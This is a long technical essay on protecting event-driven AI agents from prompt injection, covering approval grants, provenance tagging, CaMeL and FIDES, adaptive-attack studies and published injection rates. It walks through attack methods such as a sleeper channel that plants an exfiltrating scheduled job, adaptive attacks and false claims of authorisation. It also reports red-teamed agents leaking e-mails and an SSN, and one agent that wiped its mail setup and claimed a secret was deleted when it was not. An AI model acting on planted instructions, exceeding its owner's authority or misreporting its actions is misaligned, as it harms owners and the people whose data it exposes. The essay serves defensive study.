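CIBA also lets a provider require a secret user code with each request to stop unwanted prompts, but this safeguard fits event-driven agents poorly. The software must not store the code, so the user has to enter it every time. If the user is away from the session, the agent has no easy way to get it.

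The relay, CIBA and KedgeFlow therefore cover different parts of a sound approval:

| | Permission relay | CIBA | KedgeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | The tool call that is waiting | The access that the software requested | An exact action, target and set of parameters |
| Who can approve | Anyone who can reply through the channel or answer at the terminal | The user whom the provider authenticates | A controller, which can require a person's review |
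| Expiry | The dialog waits for an answer | The request expires at a set time | The grant expires at a set time |
| Reuse | One call | One token, which may allow several calls | One attempt |

The company could use CIBA to establish that the on-call engineer agreed, then have its own software issue a grant for the exact action.

### One approval, from ticket to command

Suppose a customer writes that she deleted her project plan yesterday and asks the company to restore it. Customers must log in before making such requests. The support session has a tool for proposing restores, but only a gateway holds the credential for the backups.

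1. The support session reads the ticket, finds the deletion in the logs and proposes restoring the plan to account 4127 from the previous night's backup, without overwriting anything.
2. Ordinary code takes the account number from the customer's login instead of the ticket's text. It confirms that the account owned the file and that the backup contains it.
3. The gateway stores the proposal and generates the engineer's message from it. The message shows the file, the account, the backup date and the results of the checks, with a link to the ticket.
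4. The engineer approves the request on a phone. The gateway records a grant for the stored proposal in the engineer's name, valid for one attempt within ten minutes.
5. The support session calls the restore tool. The gateway compares the call with the grant, checks that no new file has taken the old one's name, marks the grant as used and runs the restore command.
6. The backup system confirms the restore, and the support session drafts a reply for an employee to send.

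If a stranger filed a ticket requesting another customer's file, the ownership check would reject the proposal before it reached the engineer. Meta's assistant lacked this kind of check when attackers used it to reset Instagram passwords. If hostile text made the session change the account number after the approval, the call would no longer match what the engineer had approved. If the connection dropped during the restore, the engineer would look in the customer's folder before approving a second attempt.

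The procedure doesn't protect against a thief who has the customer's password, because the ownership check would pass and the engineer would see an ordinary request. For sensitive files, an employee could first phone the customer at a number already on record.

The engineer can judge this request quickly because it has only a few short fields. If the company also let the session propose arbitrary shell commands, a fake diagnostic report in a ticket could lead the session to request approval for a long repair script. The gateway would run exactly the script the engineer approved, so the company's safety would depend on the engineer noticing that the script installs a stranger's program.

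## Fourth position: decide by where the data came from

In the file-restore procedure, the gateway and the engineer examine one proposed action at a time. People who make provenance their main boundary also want to know what led the agent to propose it. Software that records the sources behind each action can stop an action that draws on a stranger's text, even when the action looks reasonable.

Supporters of this position argue that the other two checks miss what happens between them. A sender allowlist checks an event once, when it arrives. An approval request comes much later and usually shows only the action. If a stranger's e-mail on Monday shapes a request that the owner makes on Thursday, the request comes from an approved account and the approval prompt describes something the owner asked for, so neither check reveals the e-mail. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that unsafe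 behaviour can come from what influenced an action as well as from its content.

### A health check that reports to a stranger

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, call this kind of delayed route a sleeper channel. Untrusted text enters through one service, stays in the agent's memory, files or schedule, and takes effect later without any further work by the attacker. Their main example is hypothetical, but they traced it through the source code of a version of OpenClaw from April 2026:

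1. A stranger e-mails the owner a tip about running a daily health check on the computer. The e-mail includes a web address for the results.
2. The agent summarises the e-mail in a note in its long-term memory, which it keeps between sessions. The note includes the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up "that daily health-check we got the email about".
4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that sends its results to the stranger's address.

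OpenClaw lets only the owner schedule jobs, but that rule doesn't help here because the owner did ask for this job. The agent is again a confused deputy. The owner can see that the agent is creating a scheduled job, but not that the address came from the writer of an e-mail. Once the job exists, the computer's scheduler runs it without the agent, so closing the session doesn't stop it.

Text can also persist in other places. An agent following a web guide might add a line to a file that runs whenever the owner opens a terminal. A member of a group chat might persuade the agent to install a skill that the owner's private session later loads, although this requires a setting that OpenClaw leaves off by default. Maloyan and Namiot checked fewer steps of these two routes in the code than they did for the health check, which remains their best-supported example.

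### Source tags

The defence attaches a source tag to everything that enters the agent. The tag records the channel, the person or account, and the device. The owner decides which combinations of account and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too broad, because strangers can write to the same mailbox as colleagues.

When the agent makes something new from tagged data, the new item inherits every tag. If d is made from the items d₁ to dₙ, and P(d) is the set of tags behind d, then:

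P(d) = P(d₁) ∪ P(d₂) ∪ … ∪ P(dₙ)

The set of tags can grow but never shrink, so a summary of a stranger's e-mail still carries the stranger's tag. The text of the agent's own tool calls also inherits the tags of everything that has been in the model's context since the session began, so the model can't remove a tag by rewording the e-mail.

Before a consequential action runs, a gate outside the model applies a rule that, in slightly simplified notation, is:

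a may run ⇔ a ∈ C and K(a) and (P(a) ⊆ T or G(a))

Here a is the action and C is a fixed list of the kinds of action the gate recognises, such as sending a message or changing a schedule. K(a) means the software can identify the source of all the data that led to the action. T is the set of trusted tags, and G(a) means the owner has issued a fresh, single-use grant for this exact action. The gate blocks any action that would change data but isn't of a kind listed in C.

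The health check has two sources. Call the owner's tag o and the stranger's tag e, and suppose that only the owner is trusted, so T = {o}. The owner's request carries {o} and the memory note carries {e}. The job draws on both:

P(job) = {o} ∪ {e} = {o, e}

Since e is not in T, the gate blocks the job unless the owner grants it. If the owner had typed the whole job in a session that never loaded the note, P(job) would be {o} and the job would run without a prompt. Adding more trusted sources doesn't help, because one untrusted tag is enough to stop the action.

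When a job is blocked, the software has a reason to ask the owner for approval and useful information to show them. OpenClaw's existing approval system for shell commands checks the command but not where its data came from. A request based on provenance could show that the destination address came from an unknown sender's e-mail, which the owner would probably question.

### What the guarantee assumes

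Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action the gate lets through either has only trusted sources or has a valid grant from the owner. The proof depends on seven assumptions:

1. Every read or write of tracked data passes through one of ten checkpoints in the agent's software.
2. The software takes each tag from the authenticated source of the incoming data, and the model can't edit it.
3. The software can list everything that may have influenced an action, and it blocks the action if it can't.
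4. Grants arrive only through a separate, hardware-protected channel that the model can't write to.
5. Each grant carries a signature that nobody can forge, and the software identifies the approver from that signature.
6. The software keeps a permanent record of used grants, so a grant can't work twice even if two actions present it at the same moment.
7. The fingerprint that ties a grant to an action is always the same for the same action, and nobody can find a different action with a matching fingerprint.

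The hardest condition to meet is probably that every read and write must pass through a checkpoint. An agent with a shell can start programs that bypass the checkpoints, so the researchers also require a sandbox. They have written the decision rule and connected five of the ten checkpoints around the scheduled-job path, using stand-ins for some of OpenClaw's functions. All 42 of their tests pass, but the tests don't show that a complete OpenClaw installation would meet the assumptions.

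Tagging a message by its sender can also go wrong when the sender didn't write all of it. If the small company trusts its build server and tags a whole alert with the server's identity, an outside contributor's note quoted in it becomes trusted too. The proof would still hold, because the build server's tag is in T. To avoid this, the company has to tag the quoted note separately or treat the whole alert as untrusted.

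### A small probe and a missing evaluation

Maloyan and Namiot ran a small test of whether a warning in the model's context would be enough. They gave a single unnamed model the stored note with the stranger's address, OpenClaw's security warning about outside content and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 single-step trials, the model produced a valid scheduled job that would send its results to the stranger, and in the other it returned an empty answer. A two-step version produced the unwanted job in 7 of 10 trials.

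These numbers show that the warning can fail, but they don't give a reliable failure rate. With only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 7-in-10 result is about 35 to 93 per cent, and other models may behave differently. In this probe, the researchers tested the gate only by replaying the usual result in a simulated agent, not a live one. The gate blocked the job there, and the warning alone did not.

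They preregistered a larger study, publishing its design before collecting results. It would use at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence, test attacks after 50 harmless turns, and include 50 ordinary tasks to measure how much useful work the gate prevents. The paper doesn't include results from this study, and none seem to have appeared since. OpenClaw's maintainers had already turned down a community proposal for similar defences because it lacked empirical support. The paper addresses the design part of that objection but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

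Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, would keep most of the protection inside the context. They propose wrapping user commands and tool results in separate tags, adding codes that reveal tampering, and instructing the model to reject unsafe content. This is easier to add to an existing application, but the protection still depends on how the model responds to the tags, and the probe suggests it may act on the marked text anyway.

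### How CaMeL and FIDES keep strangers' text from the planner

A gate can only block an action after the model has proposed it. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems published in 2025, also keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Both build on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. The planner can call tools but doesn't normally read outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

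In CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, the planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program before it has any outside data. An interpreter then runs the program, sends outside text to the quarantined model when necessary, and restricts where each piece of data may go. A hostile ticket can change a value in the program, such as a summary, but it can't add a step. If the engineer asks for a summary of today's tickets, the program has no step that changes a server, so a ticket can't trigger a server change.

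*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or query the quarantined model about it. It can also read the text itself, but the whole context then counts as untrusted, which rules out many later actions.

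Some decisions depend on what the text contains. Suppose the engineer asks FIDES to restart the login service if the newest ticket reports a login fault. The planner can ask the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer. A false ticket could cause an unnecessary restart, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry instructions to install a program. The company would still have to decide whether a stranger's ticket should be enough to restart a live service.

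FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. For example, if a ticket may be read by the customer and support staff, and a log by support staff and engineers, only support staff may read an answer based on both:

{customer, support} ∩ {support, engineers} = {support}

The software would therefore stop the agent from sending that answer to the customer. This would keep private log data out of the reply, but it would also block a harmless answer based on the same log. FIDES doesn't prevent every leak, since someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the data.

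### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without its policy checks, and none on FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against the full system, but the researchers inspected these and concluded that they weren't real violations. Some of the cases they excluded across the whole test changed the text of an answer without changing the agent's actions, so an attacker who only wants a misleading summary could still succeed.

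The labels in this test were also unusually good. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company has to label its data before it knows where an attack will come from, and an attack through a field that it wrongly trusts would get past the checks.

The protection cost a lot of completed work, as the percentage of tasks completed without an attack shows:

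| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

The simple average falls from 84 per cent for the ordinary agent to 50 per cent for FIDES. An ordinary agent with only the checks added averages 42 per cent, so hiding text in variables recovers some of the loss. Many banking tasks failed by design, because they told the agent to follow instructions in a file that FIDES treated as untrusted. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks instead of 41.

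*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL also did well on AgentDojo, keeping attacks close to zero while still completing many tasks. However, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, so the benchmark suits a system that plans in advance. All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark require such changes, and the benchmark includes helpful instructions in outside text, such as a request to log in first on a checkout page. CaMeL completed far less work on these tasks, and the researchers found the same problem in other defences that rely on an initial plan.

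Operations work often requires a change of plan. A request to restore the previous release is easy to plan in advance. But if the engineer asks why the login page is failing, the second step depends on what the agent finds in the first log, which outsiders may have partly written. FIDES can continue after opening the log, but it then needs approval for most changes.

### Later systems

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks.

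The researchers also found that an attacker can get around the fixed plan, and they call this branch steering. An attacker who places a fake cookie notice in an advertisement may get the agent to click it, because the plan includes a step for closing such notices. The attacker affects which planned action runs and where, without adding a new one. The researchers had left out CaMeL's data restrictions because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check. An operations tool with a clear purpose, such as restarting a named service, is easier to protect.

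*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, combines provenance with limits on authority. Immediately before each tool call runs, it checks whether untrusted data could have led to an unsafe effect and whether the user's request authorised that effect. Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It lost at most three percentage points of completed work, much less than FIDES lost in its original test, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

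PACE provides mixed support for the fourth position. When the researchers removed parts of the system in 1,167 paired cases, they found that most of the security gain came from the authority check, which is closer to the second position. The version they tested can restore an action the provenance check blocked if the authority check approves it. This keeps more tasks working, but the full formal guarantee covers only a stricter version that they didn't test.

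Few of these results come from attackers who adapted to the defence. Li, Wang and colleagues tried a small adaptive search against PACE, and it failed on all 30 targets. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 2.6 per cent against another defence outside the model, but calls its results preliminary and leaves CaMeL for future work. Both tests are too small to show how these systems would do against a determined attacker with time to study them.

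### Keeping labels after a session ends

FIDES as published would not fully solve the health-check problem. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. If one run saved the e-mail summary and another retrieved it days later, the second run would need some other record that the summary came from a stranger. MemLineage stores the label with the memory entry, so it persists across sessions.

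Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for influence after the fact. Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines records of an agent's work for text the agent reworded, data that affected a decision, and effects that passed through memory. It detected these connections substantially better than FIDES on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it could help the company discover the health-check job but would not have stopped the agent from creating it. *MemLineage* adds that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store could relabel an entry as trusted.

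For scheduled jobs, the label has to last until the agent creates the job, and the gate has to check it then, because afterwards the scheduler may run the job every day without involving the agent. The company should also store the sources with the job, so that an employee who later finds a hostile e-mail can search for every job that drew on it.

### When everything in a session becomes untrusted

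Critics object that in a long session, almost everything will eventually carry an untrusted tag. Suppose one event in ten contains a stranger's text and events are independent of one another. After 20 events, the chance that the context is still clean is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent

Under Maloyan and Namiot's rule, a single such event affects every later action in the session, and shortening the history doesn't remove its tag. The engineer's harmless request to restart a service would need approval because of an unrelated ticket from that morning. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same dilemma. Narrow labels can get lost when models paraphrase and combine what they read, but distrusting everything derived from outside text could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

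The objection is right about a single long session, but even in the worst case the company is no worse off than under the third position, which requires approval for every consequential action anyway. Provenance reduces the number of requests whenever some actions have only trusted sources. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this reduction in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and rules and tries to avoid steps that would need approval. On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, they found:

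| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ask only when a label check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

The improvement over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. Approvals fell from 36.8 to 19.2, but task completion also fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent. On WASP, a test of agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. Users only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read the hostile text to decide what to do.

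Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which means marking it as trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an e-mail lists ten things to do. If the user endorses the e-mail, the agent can do all ten after one request for approval instead of ten. This saves time, but a user who overlooks a harmful item in the list has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would recognise and stop harmful actions, so their study shows how many requests people would receive but not how well they would answer them.

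The company can also keep strangers' text out of the planner's context, as FIDES does, or put it in a separate session. Tagging individual items is more precise than tagging the whole session. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for memory, so that one untrusted note doesn't affect the others. But if the model reads a trusted note and an untrusted note together, the software can't reliably determine which one influenced the model's next step. Ignoring the untrusted tag would let more work proceed, but the stranger's text could influence an action unnoticed.

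These systems also need more computation and development work. FIDES makes extra model calls to examine hidden text, and Neelou and colleagues argue that CaMeL requires developers to restructure their applications. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that such methods can be too slow for agents that must respond quickly. An operations agent may have to do so during an outage.

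Provenance checks also don't catch honest mistakes, such as deleting the only working backup, because the data that led to the mistake may all come from trusted sources. Kolluri and colleagues say that label checks can replace approvals only where those approvals exist to prevent attacks.

In the three-session arrangement, the support session reads strangers' text all day, so nearly all its actions would fail the provenance check and the company would learn little from the tags. The tags would be more useful in the operations session, where most requests come only from the engineer. If the engineer asked that session to set up a check that a customer had suggested, the note about the suggestion would add the customer's tag to the session. The gate could then prompt for approval of the destination address, while an ordinary restart the engineer requested in a fresh session would go ahead without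 a prompt.

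## Can models be relied on to ignore instructions inside events?

CaMeL, FIDES and the provenance gate exist because their designers don't trust a model to read a stranger's text and ignore the instructions in it. If a model reliably treated everything in an event as information, the small company could do without most of these controls, and a sender allowlist with ordinary permissions might be enough. Otherwise, the company has to enforce a boundary outside the model, because it wants its agent to read tickets from anyone.

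People who trust the model cite 2026 tests in which the newest models resisted nearly every injected instruction. Sceptics reply that earlier defences also had excellent results until somebody attacked them properly.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can change an attack that fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore tested 12 published defences with attacks that adapt to each one. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences guard against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules.

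In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes several candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. The researchers automated this with gradients (calculations of how small changes to the input affect the output), with an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and with a search in which a model keeps rewriting the most promising texts. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

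Most of the 12 defences failed against more than 90 per cent of attacks, although the majority had originally reported success rates near zero. The results for prompt injection include:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
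| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2 per cent. A company that relied on those figures would have badly underestimated its risk. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human attackers, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

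The researchers had advantages that a stranger submitting a ticket lacks. They set no tight limit on computing power, and their search had access to each classifier's confidence scores. Their results show that the defences can fail, but are weaker evidence of how much effort a real attack would take. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence, because classifiers stop some unsophisticated attacks.

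All 12 defences depend on how some model reacts to the attacker's text. None limits the agent's tools or tracks the data as CaMeL does, so the study isn't evidence against designs that do. If anything, it supports putting the main boundary outside the model.

### Injection rates for the 2026 models

Models have improved a lot since that study. AI companies now publish how often injections succeed in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. VentureBeat reports the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes those for Claude Opus 5, from July. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the company's flagship model, released in September. Where the table gives several attempts, the rate is the chance that at least one succeeds.

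| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, safeguards off | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
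| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, safeguards on | 15 | 8.5% |

Gray Swan is a security company that tests models with attacks collected in its online arena. On its benchmark, Opus 5's 15-attempt rate was less than half the 5.5 per cent of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Astra's rate was less than a third of the 27.0 per cent that OpenAI measured for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

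Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. In the same set of tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared it with. This could matter for a channel, where the software may present a sender's message as the user's own request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress in the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the kind of cheap, fast model a company might choose for sorting tickets.

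The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment. When it worked through a screen, a single attack succeeded about one time in six, and an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded. The coding result may not hold for an operations agent, even though it also reads text through tools, because Tenet's poisoned logs fooled a coding agent most of the time.

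As the Opus 4.6 figures show, safeguards around the model also help, though they don't stop a persistent attacker. VentureBeat put the hijack rate for Anthropic's browser agent with Opus 4.8 at 31 per cent before safeguards engaged. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on a browser agent with Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios. This is a good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

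Comparing Astra's 8.5 per cent directly with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent could be misleading. Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 15-attempt rate of 20.0 per cent on a Gray Swan benchmark, while OpenAI's gives 27.0 per cent for the same model, so the two companies probably used different attacks or settings. Their results also rank the models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, resisted indirect attacks slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Both did worse than Sol in the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published.

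These tests also have some of the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues criticised. The Gray Swan attacks in Astra's test come from competitions in the first months of 2026, so their writers were probably not targeting Astra. OpenAI's automated attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection. The 0.21 per cent therefore partly measures how well Astra handles a familiar attacker. TechRepublic similarly notes that the GPT-5.6 figures count successful attempts in test environments and don't measure the odds of a real breach.

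Another OpenAI test is closer to the conditions an event-driven agent faces. An agent with a browsing task came across a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is more impressive because OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, but the test covers only one situation.

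### The argument that agents may always be fooled

Suppose someone writes in a ticket that the account's owner has approved restoring a deleted file. The ticket contains no hidden command, and restoring files is part of the agent's job. The agent should restore the file only if the owner approved it, but it can't verify that from the ticket's text alone.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that this is the harder form of the problem and that separating instructions from data won't solve it. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and under what conditions it may be shared. An attacker can lie about any of these to get the agent to take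 an action that would be right if the lie were true.

Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the owner approved the restore, and in the other an attacker made the approval up. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on the ticket. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p and wrongly obeys the false one with probability p, so:

P(wrong refusal) + P(wrong action) = (1 − p) + p = 1

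A more cautious model lowers p but refuses more honest customers, so the sum doesn't fall. A more capable model can't reduce the sum either, because the evidence is the same in both situations. Only more evidence can reduce it, such as a login that proves who filed the ticket.

The researchers then tested an e-mail assistant that could send messages but whose user had authorised only reading tasks, such as summaries. An attacking model read the assistant's standing instructions and wrote e-mails meant to make a reply seem appropriate. For each of 150 scenarios, it had three runs of up to 15 tries, with feedback after each. Both the attacker and the assistant were Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attack succeeded in 96.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.67 per cent for ordinary e-mails not developed this way. The most common method was a false claim that the user had already given permission.

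The best of these e-mails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding 63.3 per cent of the time against GPT-5.4, 89.3 per cent against GPT-5.2 and 92.6 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. In a separate test on 8,400 e-mails, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard classifier did about as well as guessing at telling such false claims of authority from neutral requests.

Two further experiments involved no attacker. In the first, an e-mail thread contained one request that the user had authorised and another that they hadn't. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65 per cent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. A clear rule that outside messages needed the user's approval cut these rates to 12, 0 and 0 per cent, so plain written rules are worth having. They matter for Claude Code because it handles waiting events together, which could lead it to act on unauthorised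 requests even when every sender is honest.

The other experiment gives a reason to be careful about starting a new session for each event. Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 per cent of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated when it had no record of earlier legitimate requests, and 7.0 per cent when it had one. The record helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro less. A new session keeps out old hostile text, but it also removes examples of what the user normally allows.

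The argument is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their proof doesn't establish that two indistinguishable situations will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The small company can verify quite a lot. If the engineer's real messages arrive only from an account that passes the sender check, software outside the model can reject a ticket's claim that the engineer has already agreed. The ownership check on file restores works similarly. The proof applies to whatever the company can't check, such as a customer's account of what went wrong.

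The 96.7 per cent figure also needs care because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and received feedback, and the forbidden action was only sending an e-mail. A model might be more suspicious of a request to install a program. The researchers tested neither Opus 5 nor Astra, which may do better, but a newer model would still not have the missing evidence.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

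*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) let twenty AI researchers try to break six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, whereas the earlier tests used prepared scenarios. People could reach the agents through Discord and e-mail. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and unrestricted shell access, in some cases with administrator rights. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

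Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but the agents did most of what other people asked, even when the request had no clear purpose and didn't benefit the owner. This included running shell commands and transferring files. They mainly refused requests that looked obviously suspicious, such as one for their own configuration files.

In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent e-mails. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine e-mails that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but then disclosed the whole e-mail containing it.

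In a third case, an agent did damage but revealed little. A researcher persuaded it to protect a secret she had e-mailed it. The agent had no tool for deleting a message, so it wiped its local e-mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the provider's server, and the agent's owner had to set up the e-mail again.

Much of this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because people asked directly for what they wanted. A model that ignored every hidden instruction could still fail in this way if it treated anyone who wrote to it as entitled to an answer. This has also happened outside the laboratory, when strangers attacked Meta's support assistant by openly asking for password resets.

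The agents also resisted some attacks, refusing to help forge an e-mail and not following malicious instructions that a researcher broadcast to them. Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches, but they say they set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate their frequency. They report no attack success rate that a company could use. Six agents on two models are too few for general conclusions about models, and the participants were experts trying to cause trouble.

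The study also can't show which boundary would have helped most, because it had no comparison group with narrower permissions or stricter sender checks. Its agents were less autonomous than an operations agent would be, since people started most of their actions and scheduled jobs often failed to run. But the study shows that a capable model with broad permissions and an open inbox won't necessarily work out whose instructions to follow.

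### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt to fool the agent succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance in a hundred. At the 0.2 per cent rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5, the chance of at least one success would be about 18 per cent in a hundred attempts and about 86 per cent in a thousand.

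Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that model, from November 2025, of 4.7 per cent after one strong attack, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the formula would give 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after a hundred.

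The formula gives too high an estimate because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, one kind of ticket in a hundred always fools the agent and the rest never do. A ticket chosen at random then succeeds 1 per cent of the time, but sending the same ticket a hundred times still gives only a 1 per cent chance of success. Most of the attacker's successes come early, in the easy situations, and attacks in the other situations may keep failing for a long time.

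An attacker who understands the agent can do far better than the formula predicts, although one who keeps sending similar tickets will do worse. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, 45 independent attempts at the original 0.67 per cent success rate would have had about a 26 per cent chance of at least one success, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 96.7 per cent of the time. Most of that gain didn't require persistence, since the attacker's first e-mail worked 61.4 per cent of the time.

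An open ticket form suits an attacker who improves an attack through repeated attempts. Tickets are free to send, and a blocked sender can usually return under another name. The agent reads every ticket as it arrives, including at night. If it replies automatically, each reply may show the attacker why an attempt failed. The company can reduce this risk by limiting tickets per customer and having an employee check replies before they go out.

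Those limits don't stop an attacker from practising on the same model in a similar set-up, much as Khan tested his attack on a copy of Cline's repository. They may not even need the same model, given how well Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's e-mails transferred between models. The company might receive only a single hostile ticket, the version that finally worked after a thousand failed attempts elsewhere, so it could learn very little about how hard someone had tried by counting suspicious tickets.

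### The test that would settle the disagreement

No published figure measures how often a determined outsider can take over a session that has been receiving events for days, which is what the small company needs to know. Gray Swan counted attempts, up to 100 for Opus 4.5, but used separate scenarios instead of one long session. *Agents of Chaos* used long-running agents but didn't count attempts. Maloyan and Namiot's probe, which produced 19 unwanted jobs in 20 trials, came closer to a delayed attack but was very small.

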